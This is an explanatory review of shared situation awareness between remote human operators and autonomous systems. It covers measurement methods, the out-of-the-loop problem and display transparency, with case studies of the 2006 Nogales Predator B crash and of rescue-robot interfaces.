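# Shared situation awareness between human operators and autonomous systems, and how displays can support it

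## What shared situation awareness means and why remote operators lose it

Situation awareness (SA) is perceiving what matters in a changing situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. It is a term from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and was at first used mostly in aviation. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members hold the same correct picture of what more than one of them needs to know. Researchers developed both ideas for teams of people, such as aircrews and military staffs, and have since extended them to a person and a machine working together.

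The extension matters most in remote supervision, where people oversee drones, ships, driverless taxis or software from another place through sensors, displays and a communication link. The operator is the person responsible. The agent is the machine or software that plans or acts on its own within limits that people set. Remote operators often cannot tell what the agent is doing, what data it is using, or what it will do next.

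Suppose a survey drone is flying a route of six waypoints by itself while its operator watches from a control room. The headwind has risen since take-off, and the drone has burnt more fuel than planned. The operator still believes the drone can finish the route and get home, but it no longer can.

### Endsley's definitions

Most work in the field starts from Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides this definition into three levels. Level 1 is the perception of "the elements in the environment", within some bounds of space and time. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

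The drone's operator may have no problem at level 1, since the gauge reads 38 percent and the operator knows it. The mistake is at level 2, where the operator doesn't realize that 38 percent is too little to finish the route in this headwind. This leads to a mistake at level 3, where the operator expects a routine landing although the drone is on course to run short of fuel after the fourth waypoint. A line on the map marking the furthest point from which the drone can still return might help, because the operator would no longer have to do the comprehension and projection unaided. A bigger fuel gauge would not help, because the operator already reads the gauge correctly.

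The levels are interlocking cycles rather than stages that a person passes through in order. The psychologist Barry McGuinness described them this way, and Nofi (2000) endorses his point in *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, a study for the US defence research agency DARPA. An operator who already expects the drone to finish will check the fuel less often, so a wrong projection reduces the perception that could correct it. Nofi also reports that one researcher had counted 15 definitions of situation awareness, and that a former adviser at the US Navy's fighter school called the term "squishy and ill-defined". Endsley's wording has since become the usual reference point, though people still disagree about what it refers to.

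For teams she added two further definitions, which people in the field often confuse. Team situation awareness is the degree to which "every team member has the SA required for his or her ...". Shared situation awareness is "the degree to which team members possess the same SA on shared SA requirements". If the drone has a second crew member who runs the camera, the pilot needs fuel, wind and engine data, while the camera operator needs light, focus and the time of arrival at each site. If the camera operator has noticed the fuel problem but the pilot has not, the crew's team awareness is still deficient, because the pilot's job depends on that knowledge and the camera operator's does not. Shared awareness concerns only what both need to know, such as whether the drone will reach the sixth waypoint, so neither needs everything on the other's screen. Nofi similarly describes shared awareness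 as the overlapping parts of individual awareness that are essential to the mission.

Endsley's second definition requires only that the operator and the system have the same picture, so it can be met when both are wrong. If the drone's fuel sensor sticks at 60 percent, for example, the flight software and the operator will have the same incorrect fuel level. A useful standard therefore also requires the shared picture to be correct, and any measurement needs an independent record of the facts to check it against.

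### When one party is a machine

A drone's "awareness" consists of stored data about position, fuel, wind and plan, and the estimates its software computes from them. The National Academies use the term "AI self-awareness", but in a footnote they limit it to a system's tracking of its own performance and capabilities, without implying consciousness.

An operator needs to know about more than fuel and weather. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* separates three kinds of situation awareness (SA) that a person and an agent need between them. Taskwork SA covers the job itself, here the fuel, the wind and the remaining waypoints. Agent SA covers the agent's state, here the autopilot's mode, how good its fuel estimate is, and what it will do when the fuel reaches the reserve. Teamwork SA covers who is doing what, including who decides to turn back.

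These can fail one at a time. Suppose the operator does notice the shortage but believes the drone will turn for home by itself when it reaches the reserve, when in fact someone has configured the software to leave that decision to the operator. The operator now understands the task correctly, but the drone flies on because the operator is waiting for the software to turn it around. Crewed aviation has had similar accidents. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible error of mode awareness, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On that account, the pilots knew where they wanted to go but were wrong about what they had told the autopilot to do.

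It is less settled whether the agent must also have a correct picture of the operator. The National Academies say only that an AI system "may" need a model of its human teammates' state, and they list whether such a model improves performance as an open research question. A model of the operator could help the system decide when to raise an alert. For example, the drone's software could alert an operator who last opened the fuel page twenty minutes ago, and stay quiet for one who had just replanned the route. Engineers already write such requirements into specifications. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories. One category, team performance monitoring, has the human and robot track each other's behaviour, with operator fatigue as an example of what the system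 should detect. Another, information sharing, allows for data to flow in both directions between them.

A list of requirements is evidence of what engineers want, but not that the result helps. A model of the operator can also be wrong. If the operator's gaze merely crosses the fuel warning and the software infers from an eye tracker that the operator has read it, the software would suppress an alert the operator needed. The National Academies add that if the agent changes its behaviour according to its estimate of the operator, the operator has to understand those changes or the agent becomes harder to predict.

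Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, conclude that current autonomous systems cannot form shared awareness with people because they lack three things: requisite variety (a repertoire of responses as varied as the situations that can arise), the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and an "algedonic" feedback loop, meaning a signal akin to pain or pleasure that marks something as urgent. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and depends largely on how "shared" is defined. Humr and colleagues require two rational parties who give the same meaning to what they see. Endsley's definition requires less. One can compare an operator's answer about the fuel with the figure in the drone's memory, and both with the actual tank, without deciding whether the drone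 understands anything. This narrower sense is the one that experiments can test, but meaning still matters in it, because an operator and a flight program can have the same number and use it differently.

A second challenge comes from researchers who define team awareness by how members interact, and who care less about whether their individual pictures of the situation match. Humr and colleagues trace this view to Gorman and colleagues (2012), who stressed communicating and coordinating over time so that information reaches the right team member at the right place and moment. In the drone's case, this means checking whether the software sent a fuel warning before the last point of safe return, whether the warning reached the operator, and whether the operator's reply changed the route. A crew could score well when a researcher compares their pictures and still lose the drone five minutes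 later because nobody passed on a change in the wind. The drone can also be saved when the operator has no idea of the fuel state, if a colleague gets the warning and reroutes it in time.

The interaction view catches failures that a snapshot misses, and it suits teams of people and machines because message logs record who sent what and when. But communication can look just as smooth when the fuel figure being shared is wrong. The older approach has better measures. The National Academies note that shared awareness is also called "common ground", a term from the study of conversation, and that researchers who tried to apply common-ground methods found them difficult to use and short of measures. The older approach points designers toward a better display, while the interaction view points them toward a better rule for who tells whom, and a remote crew may need both.

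### How researchers measure it

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first analyse the job and list what the operator needs to know at each of the three levels. They use the list to write SA probes, which are questions whose answers they can check against the true state of the situation. The operator then does the job in a simulator. The simulation freezes at a moment the operator cannot predict, the screens go blank, and the operator answers a batch of probes from memory, such as how much fuel is left, whether it is enough for the route, and where the drone will be when it reaches the reserve. The simulation then resumes. Afterwards, the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record and report the share that were correct. SAGAT remains in use. It was among the measures in a 2026 study at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical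 research laboratory, in which 24 army aviators worked through four sessions of a multitasking simulation with adaptive automation.

SAGAT requires pausing the task, which is impossible with a real drone in flight. Critics also object that blanking the screens tests memory, when a good operator may remember little but know exactly where to look.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) addresses that objection by leaving the screens on and the task running. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting. The operator accepts it when there is a moment to spare, and the delay gives a rough measure of workload, the mental effort the task demands. The researchers then ask the question and time the answer. Operators who know the fuel state, or know where to find it, will answer faster than those who have lost track and have to search. However, the questions can interfere with what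 they measure. Asking whether the fuel will last could alert the operator to a problem and so correct the error the question was meant to detect. Operators also put questions off when they are busiest, which leaves less data from the moments that matter most.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is much cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators judge how heavily the situation demanded their attention, how much attention they had to supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply:

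SA = U − (D − S)

Self-ratings diverge from SAGAT and SPAM because people cannot take into account what they do not know they are missing. The drone operator can see the gauge and the route, and nothing has gone wrong yet, so he or she would sincerely report a high level of understanding. McGuinness, whose analysis Nofi reports, treated judging the reliability of one's own picture as a separate ability, which he called metacognition. Confidence can even fall as awareness improves, as when an operator notices that the fuel figures do not add up. The result of the flight may also influence a rating given after landing. A self-rating is therefore best read as a measure of confidence. It is useful because confidence determines whether an operator looks for more information, but it cannot replace SAGAT or SPAM.

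To measure shared awareness, the researchers also put the same probe to every team member who needs the answer, then compare the answers with one another and with the truth. For a drone, they take the answer from its data log. The comparison separates three situations that call for different remedies: only the operator is wrong, only the drone's estimate is wrong, or both are wrong in the same way.

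Opinions differ on how mature these tools are. Nofi found in 2000 that there was no generally accepted, objective way to measure situation awareness in individuals or groups. Two decades later, the National Academies counted well-developed objective measures among the concept's main advantages. The quality of the measures is still under review. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews the existing systematic reviews, focusing on psychometric quality, meaning how consistently the measures work and whether they measure what they are meant to.

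### Do the scores predict performance?

This effort is worthwhile only if people with better awareness also perform better. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in military operations and many other fields, in which SA predicted performance. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues disputed that reading because they objected to selecting results by statistical significance. Small experiments produce noisy estimates, and the significant ones are disproportionately those in which luck made the link look large. A reviewer who collects only significant results will overestimate the link and make the theory hard to refute, because the studies that failed to find a link are left out. In their own meta-analysis, Bakdash and colleagues argued that SA scores predict performance only weakly.

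The newest pooled estimate is more favorable. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), published in *Ergonomics*, combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. It also examined seven factors that might raise or lower SA. Task type had the strongest association with SA, and six further variables accounted for part of the variation between studies.

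The difference between a "weak" and a "moderate" correlation may be small. By the usual convention in psychology, a correlation of 0.1 is small and one of 0.3 is medium, so a modest shift in the estimate can change the label. A modest link between awareness and performance is also roughly what one should expect. An operator who understands the fuel problem perfectly may still choose a bad diversion field, and a tailwind or software that turns back on its own may save an operator who missed it. The probes also sample only a few moments of a long task. Finally, a correlation doesn't show whether awareness produces good performance or whether able operators simply score well on both.

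A gain in SA scores is encouraging but incomplete evidence that a new display helps. A trial that also records whether operators made better decisions is much more informative.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The people who most need awareness of an automated system are badly placed to have it. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and slower recovery seen in people who watch automation instead of doing the task. The National Academies define it as being slower both to detect that something is wrong and to understand the problem once it is detected.

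In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe several causes of these problems. People become less vigilant when they spend a long time watching for a rare event. They also become complacent about reliable automation and check it less. When they only approve or reject a computer's actions, they take in information passively, without the planning and choosing that would make them work out what it means. Manual skills also fade with disuse, which matters most when the automation fails and the person has to take over.

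Automation can also hide a problem from operators, even when they are aboard the aircraft. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific on which one engine was gradually failing. The autopilot compensated and kept the aircraft flying straight, so the crew did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. In Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew relied on an automatic warning that failed to sound, and took off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. All but one of the people on board died.

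Most later writers cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules, and varied how much of the decision the program took over. When the program failed, the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide, and the slower decisions went with lower SA. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) recounts the finding that people who processed information passively could still be aware of the low-level facts (level 1), but their comprehension of how the situation was changing (level 2) suffered. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. The drone's operator fits this pattern closely, since he or she could recite the fuel reading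 but never had to work out what it implied, because the software had planned the route.

They also found that the damage depended on the degree of automation. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight-deck research, concludes from their study that an intermediate level of automation can make up for the awareness lost under full automation. Kaber and Endsley tested that idea across ten levels, from manual control to full automation. They created the levels by dividing a control task into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it) and assigning each to the human, the computer or both. Thirty university students eliminated coloured boxes that moved across a screen towards a deadline at its centre. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, at random intervals, and left the student in manual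 control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they worked out the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They performed worse when they and the computer generated strategies jointly, and it made no significant difference whether the student or the computer then chose among the options. Under manual control, the highest number of boxes reached the deadline unattended. For the drone, this suggests letting the software fly while the operator stays engaged by choosing the route, although students handling coloured boxes are in a very different situation from operators working at night in a control room.

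*User Centered Design (VII)* summarises a 2014 analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found this trade-off more generally. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, while situation awareness and manual skill decline. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Endsley's bleaker conclusion, which she calls the automation conundrum, is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when it fails.

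Safety claims often depend on confusing two meanings of "loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, through which a person can act on a system, from an information loop, through which a person stays informed about it, and interprets Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about the information loop. An operator with a working "return home" button is in the control loop, but will not press the button if they don't know that fuel is low. A rule that requires a human in the loop can therefore be met by giving the operator controls, even if the operator lacks the information needed to use them.

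People need time to take back control from an automated system. In a paper for a vehicle-safety conference, Schwarz cites data on drivers who took over from a highly automated car. They could need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to fully stabilize it, even though they had a direct view of the road, which remote operators lack.

### What distance adds

Remote operators have all the problems of people who monitor automation, and several more, including the loss of sensory cues. A pilot on board feels the engine run rough, hears the wind rise and notices the nose pitch up without deciding to check anything. A remote operator gets this information only if engineers designed the system to measure and display it. These cues would alert someone whose attention has drifted, so their absence does the most harm to an operator who is only monitoring.

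The view is also narrow. A camera shows a small part of what a person on the spot would see by turning their head, and the operator has to rely on memory or another display for the rest. The drone's camera may be pointing at the ground it is surveying while the cloud that marks the change in the wind builds up behind it. The operator then has to combine video, a map and a column of numbers into a single understanding of the situation, which is itself work at level 2.

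Because of delay in the link, displays show the drone's state as it was when the data was sent, and a command such as turning back also takes time to reach the drone. The delay hardly matters for fuel, which changes slowly, but it can matter a great deal when there is an obstacle ahead, because the operator must project forward from old data just to know where the drone is now.

Employers often assign several machines to one person because that is how remote supervision saves money. An operator who gives each of six drones twenty seconds in turn leaves each one unobserved for 100 seconds of every two minutes, and on each visit has to recall which drone it is and what it was doing. More generally, Kaber and Endsley write that automation leaves the person monitoring it with less to control and often with too many components to watch. The operator in the example may have understood the fuel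 state well at the second waypoint, then spent ten minutes on another drone.

Many remote operators do not watch continuously. They join partway through, at a shift change or in response to an alarm, and have not seen what happened earlier. The National Academies identify this as a difficulty for teams that form at short notice, whose members come and go at different times and need frequent, efficient updates. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reproduced the problem in a simulated drone task. Twice in each trial, the researchers took participants away to do something else, then brought them back when a convoy reached a set location and they had to choose a course of action. An operator who returns to the fuel problem in this way sees a reading of 38 percent, but not that it was 60 percent fifteen minutes earlier. They see the rate of loss, which is the real warning, only if the display shows it.

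### Transparency and explanation

If the operator cannot feel, see or remember enough, the display has to supply what is missing. It can do this through transparency and explanation, which Endsley distinguishes by time and purpose. Transparency means showing, during the work, what an agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. It covers the present and near future, and supports situation awareness. Explanation deals mainly with the past. It gives the reasons for an agent's behaviour, usually afterwards, and builds the operator's mental model, the lasting knowledge of how a system works that a person brings to each new situation.

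In the drone's case, transparency would mean marking on the map where the fuel will reach the reserve, naming the headwind as the cause, showing a band for the estimate's uncertainty, and stating that the software will not turn back without an order. The US Army's SAT model sorts such content into three levels: plans and actions, reasoning, and predicted outcomes with their uncertainty. An explanation might come at the debriefing, where the operator learns that the planning software relied on the wind forecast from before take-off and did not update it in flight. Knowing this would have been of little use as the drone passed its last safe turning point, but it could lead the operator to check the wind early on the next flight.

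Transparency and explanation overlap because both can tell an operator why a system acts as it does, and the terms are used inconsistently. For example, *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* uses "explanations" for information that drivers receive on the road so that they can recover their awareness in time. Under Endsley's division, this is transparency. It is safer to ask when a display's information arrives and what the operator can still do with it than to rely on either term.

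Transparency has a drawback, because every mark on the map takes some attention to read and an operator with six drones has very little to spare. The mark for the fuel reserve is worth showing only if the operator sees it in time and turns the drone round, and only a trial with real operators can establish whether that happens.

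## The 2006 Predator B drone crash near Nogales, Arizona

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) hit a hillside northwest of Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The pilot, at a ground control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, had shut down the engine 17 minutes before the crash without realizing it. Investigators later found nothing wrong with the engine. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) reports that the crash led to the first investigation of an unmanned aircraft accident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

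### One lever with two functions

General Atomics, the drone's manufacturer, flew it for CBP under contract. The pilot normally flew from one of two nearly identical consoles in the control station, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Both consoles had the same levers so that either could fly the aircraft if the other failed, but a lever's function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

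The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes how the condition lever worked on each console. On the flying console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed it, and the aft position feathered the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. On the camera console, which was also the backup for flying, the lever controlled the camera's iris. Moving it forward opened the iris, moving it aft narrowed it, and the middle position locked it. Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so on a routine flight the backup console was already set to stop the engine as soon as someone transferred control to it.

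The checklist covered this hazard. It required the pilot to set the second console's levers to match the first's before a transfer, with a pilot in each seat in case they needed to switch back. CBP's procedures let the avionics technician fill the second pilot's role.

### From the frozen screen to the crash

Before take-off, the crew could not connect the first console to the aircraft. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, and both then worked. The drone left at 18:51, almost two hours late. The accident pilot began his second shift at 03:00. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, but only 27 on the Predator B.

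Soon afterwards, the lower screen on the pilot's console went blank. When it came back, the data from the aircraft had frozen. The crews were used to such lockups, and a log in the control station listed 16 since December. He called his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp, while the technician urged him to switch consoles. The Border Patrol agent gave up his seat and left the room.

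The pilot later said that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He did check that the stability system was on and the ignition was "hot", which are the first two items on the list. The third is to match the condition lever. The recorded data and air traffic control's records show what happened next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | The pilot transfers control to the second console. |
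| 03:32:58 | The condition lever is in the "stop" position. |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the heads-down display. |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears. |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up, then down. |
| 03:34:11 | The drone enters a left turn. |
| 03:35:03 | All telemetry and video stop. |
| 03:40 | The pilot tells air traffic control that he has lost the link. |
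| About 03:50 | The drone hits the ground. |
| About 06:30 | Searchers find the wreckage. |

After the transfer, the pilot noticed that the drone was losing altitude but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. They decided to shut off the ground data terminal, which carried the radio link, so that the drone would begin its lost-link procedure, in which it flies by itself until someone restores contact. The technician switched off the circuit breaker.

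The pilot expected the drone to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a preset course, but it had no engine power and glided down until it fell below the station's line of sight. The instructor arrived shortly after the terminal shut down, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions, but by then the crew could not re-establish contact.

### What the crew could see

The pilot first lost information before the transfer, when the screen froze and stopped showing what the aircraft was doing. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, adds that the system did not diagnose lockups or display a fault message, so pilots had to infer a lockup from figures that had stopped updating. The autopilot's altitude, speed and heading holds were on, so there was probably time to read the checklist, but the pilot could not confirm that from the frozen screen.

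The condition lever's position was visible, but no one noticed it. The position was also misleading, because the lever normally sat in the middle when the console was running the camera, and it did not move when its function changed.

Information about the engine failure was present but poorly displayed. The engine-out warning appeared on the heads-down display within four seconds of the transfer, but that display also held a great deal of other data, including several highlighted warnings in no order of priority. On the first console, the heads-up display would normally also have shown the pilot engine figures, which turned red when they fell below normal. The second console's heads-up display omitted these figures because camera operators did not use them.

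The alarm was misleading because the same tone sounded for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the drone had lost its satellite connection. The drone did shut down its satellite equipment to save battery power once the engine stopped, so he may have been right about the lost connection but missed that the engine failure had caused it.

The most serious mistake was believing that the second console had locked up, when telemetry shows it was working. The NTSB thought the pilot most likely could not tell it was working because the heads-up display was blank. A second lockup was plausible, because swapping the processor cards could have moved the original fault to the backup console. The investigators concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognized that it had failed. The crew lost the means to restart it when they switched off the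 terminal. In terms of Endsley's levels, the pilot perceived the descent but did not comprehend it, and so projected a climb that could not happen. He and the technician shared the same incorrect picture of the situation.

They were also wrong about the lost-link procedure. Another pilot had set its initial altitude to 9,000 feet at the start of the mission, and nobody had raised it for the area where the drone was now flying. The software skipped the initial climb if the aircraft was already above the set altitude, so even with a working engine, a drone at 15,000 feet would have descended towards 9,000. The setting was available in the control station, but nobody noticed it, and the investigators found that pilots did not understand what it would do.

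The backup systems failed because they depended on the engine. The drone had shut down its satellite link to save power. That link provided a second, limited way to control the drone, and the automatic ignition could not work without it. The drone's software also could not reopen the fuel valve by itself.

Air traffic controllers had a different false picture of the flight. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that the transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, stopped at about 03:33 when the drone went onto battery power. The controllers assumed the drone would fly home, as it had after earlier lost links, and their supervisor expected to hear within about 45 minutes that it had landed. But CBP had changed the lost-link route without telling them. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, although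 the controllers did not know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours.

### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist when switching consoles and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. CBP had verbally approved the pilot before he completed his training, on condition that an instructor be present. The contributing factors were the repeated and unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and CBP's inadequate oversight of the program.

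The board issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP. The first was to have General Atomics modify the system so that crews could not accidentally shut down the engine. The second was to provide clear visual and audible indications of critical faults, ordered by urgency. The board also asked CBP to find and correct the cause of the lockups, keep the transponder powered after an engine failure, and develop a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link.

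The board wanted a backup pilot or equivalent readily available, lost-link routes that could end in a safe crash zone, and regular face-to-face reviews between drone pilots and controllers. It also asked CBP to make sure pilots were proficient in emergency procedures and knew what the aircraft would do after losing its link.

### Was it the checklist or the design?

There is a good case for blaming the crash on the failure to follow the checklist. The checklist was available at the console and covered the lever, and following it would have kept the engine running. The instructor saw the error as soon as he looked at the controls. Werfelman quotes Mark Rosenker, the board's chairman, as saying that "the pilot is still the pilot", and Rosenker stressed that a remote pilot has the same responsibilities as one on a flight deck.

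The pilot's training and experience help explain the omission. He had not completed five of the required training events, including the one on handing over control in flight, and his records listed no specific training in switching consoles. Most of his drone experience was on the Predator A, which did not have a condition lever that needed matching.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues put more weight on the design. They describe the error as mode confusion, in which a person overlooks a system's state and the system then behaves unexpectedly. They argue that designers should allow for operator mistakes, and propose automation that warns the pilot and blocks a transfer of control if the levers do not match. In *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Johnson and Shea (2008) add that the second console's displays were still set up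 for the camera operator. They note that similar systems reconfigure the displays automatically when control moves.

Carrigan and colleagues also say that the NTSB concentrated on the operators' immediate errors and missed the organizations' complacency and the need for reliability analysis. This is somewhat unfair, because in its letter to CBP the board wrote that giving one lever two functions "can cause an unsafe condition", criticized CBP and General Atomics for accepting the lockups as routine, and noted that CBP had not required a comprehensive safety assessment of the system. The board and its critics agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over which belong in the statement of probable cause.

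The design explanation seems more useful. The pilot could stop the engine simply by leaving the lever where camera operators normally left it. The checklist was the main protection against this, and crews needed it just when a console had failed and they were likely to be rushing.

Another crew had made the same mistake before. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew flying the Altair, a very similar General Atomics drone, switched operating positions and accidentally cut off the fuel, but they restarted the engine. This earlier incident makes the mistake harder to blame on one careless pilot.

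Blocking mismatched transfers would probably have prevented the crash, but it would not have fixed the displays. If the engine had stopped for another reason, a pilot at the second console would still have had to find the warning among the others.

Concannon and Worrells report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that General Atomics changed the hardware and software to prevent inadvertent shutdowns. In 2012 they surveyed 39 of the fewer than 100 crew members who operated the company's drones in US airspace. Thirty-four agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent inadvertent shutdowns. Twenty-eight agreed that the visual indications of critical faults were adequate, and 24 said the same of the audible ones. Twenty-one disagreed that the controls reflected contemporary human factors engineering.

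These answers are opinions rather than tests of the equipment. Concannon worked for General Atomics, which makes the favorable answers less persuasive but does not explain the unfavorable ones.

### Later accidents and reviews

Operators of other drones have also stopped engines by mistake. On 3 August 2006, less than four months after Nogales, a contractor flying an MQ-1 Predator in Nevada shut off the engine by pressing the wrong switch while trying to retract the landing gear. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* put the damage to the aircraft at $1,436,765. Concannon and Worrells also mention an Army Shadow drone that crashed after someone accidentally sent an engine shut-off command as it was returning to land. In both accidents the operator gave a wrong command, whereas the Nogales pilot left a lever where it was and its function changed.

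Broader reviews only partly support the idea that Nogales was typical. An analysis of 60 accident reports, focused on loss of control in flight, found that design and manufacturing errors were the leading cause, with 22 events (34 percent). In 35 events (55 percent), nobody attempted a recovery. This fits the Nogales case, where the crew never tried to restart the engine, although the figure does not show how many of the other aircraft could have been recovered. Among events involving remotely piloted aircraft from 2006 to 2015, technical problems contributed more than human factors. An earlier review of US military accidents found human factors issues in 21 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the aircraft.

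Accidents like Nogales fit several categories. The console locked up, the lever had two functions, the pilot skipped a checklist, and CBP let him fly before he had finished his training. Johnson and Shea cite a review of Air Force Predator accidents which noted that analysts had attributed the same data to different causes. Totals for "human factors" or "equipment" therefore cannot show how often a control's position misled a crew about the state of the aircraft. To count those cases, a reviewer would have to read the individual reports and compare what each crew believed with what the aircraft recorded.

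## Video, map and augmented-reality displays for search-and-rescue robots

Researchers can make that comparison directly with rescue robots because they can film the robot and its operator at the same time. These robots search for survivors in buildings that are too unstable for people to enter, while an operator drives them from outside. Casper and Murphy documented the attempts to use robots after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but few researchers get near a real disaster site, so most of the evidence comes from training exercises and mock disaster sites.

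Operators in the early 2000s had only basic displays. In 2002, one competition team drove four Sony robot dogs using a video window and some on-screen buttons. The team's larger robot sent video that updated only once or twice a second. Neither video feed showed how wide the robot was, what was behind it, or which room it was in.

### What operators talked about and what they hit

Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, observed five operators at a disaster-response training exercise and analysed how they talked with their teammates. In 54 percent of their statements, the operators were trying to perceive or comprehend the situation, the first two of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The robot's condition and how it was situated accounted for 38 percent of all statements, while its surroundings accounted for 13 percent. Another 21 percent were about navigation and 16 percent about search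 strategy.

The robots stood still for 49 percent of the recorded time. Operators probably spent much of that time looking around, but a stationary robot may also be stuck, so the figure does not directly measure time spent on awareness. *LASSOing HRI*, by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, cites more direct evidence from an earlier study, in which operators spent an average of 30 percent of their time solely on gaining or regaining awareness, even though they were searching under time pressure.

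The Miami operators made up for what they could not see by asking teammates. Burke concluded that robot-assisted search is a job for a team, not one person, and that operators need a new mental model to make sense of what a robot shows them. Five tired people at one exercise are limited evidence for a general rule, but the finding supports researchers who look for team awareness in communication, since an operator who was lost could often recover by talking to someone.

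Competitions let researchers compare more robots. In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury followed the robot rescue contest at the annual AAAI artificial intelligence conference from 2002 to 2004. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had built an arena with three sections, ranging from a lightly damaged office to a heap of rubble with a collapsed floor. The victims were mannequins, some with heating pads or tape recorders that played calls for help. Each operator sat at a remote station and had at most 20 minutes.

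The researchers filmed the screens and the robots, and mapped the robots' routes. Scholtz's *Beyond Usability Evaluation* used four of the robot systems from the 2002 contest as a case study. For that contest, the researchers classified every second of each run by what the operator was doing. From 2003 they focused on critical incidents, such as a robot hitting a victim or damaging the arena, and linked each one to a loss of awareness of the robot's status, location or activities. They could not interrupt a contest to question operators about their situation awareness, so they inferred what operators believed from what went wrong. This method would miss an operator who was completely lost but hit nothing.

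In 2002 an operator drove for several minutes without noticing that the camera was turned off-centre, a lapse similar to the unnoticed lever at Nogales. Nothing on the screen indicated the camera's position. If the camera points left, the middle of the picture no longer shows where the robot is going, so the operator may steer around obstacles that are not in the way and drive into others that are out of view. The operator's team averaged three minor and three major penalties per run that year. In 2003 its designers added indicators for the camera's pan, tilt and zoom, and major penalties fell to 0.4 per run, although minor ones rose slightly to 3.2.

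Yanco and Drury compared the years by scoring each run as the number of victims found, minus 0.25 for each minor penalty and 1 for each major one. The 2002 winners found the most victims, 5.3 per run, but also had the most minor penalties, 10 per run, and averaged a score of 2.8. Another team's score rose from 1.8 to 2.2 to 3.0 over the three years as it reduced its display from 14 text windows and four small graphic ones to a single window, with the video filling 47 percent of the screen. Most of the gain came from fewer penalties rather than more victims found.

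The researchers drew several guidelines from these results, including using a single monitor, making the video window large and keeping windows from overlapping. They noted that every team that came first or second, except the 2002 winners, had used one monitor. Their own scores give much less support for the single-monitor guideline. Across the 13 finalist entries, single-monitor teams averaged about 1.6 and the others about 1.4. In 2003 a team with four monitors averaged 2.6, ahead of the two single-monitor teams that placed first and second, although it had three operators and the contest penalized extra operators. The official rankings also depended on factors such as map quality.

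The evidence on video size is mixed too. Yanco and Drury found no strong correlation between window size and performance across all the teams. They say that the team with the off-centre camera did best in the year when its video window was largest, but its video had a whole monitor in 2002 and only 9.6 percent of a shared screen in 2003. The team had also finished its mapping software in between, so any of several changes could explain the improvement. The robot's shape matters as well, since a round robot that can turn on the spot will hit fewer things than a rectangular one, regardless of the display.

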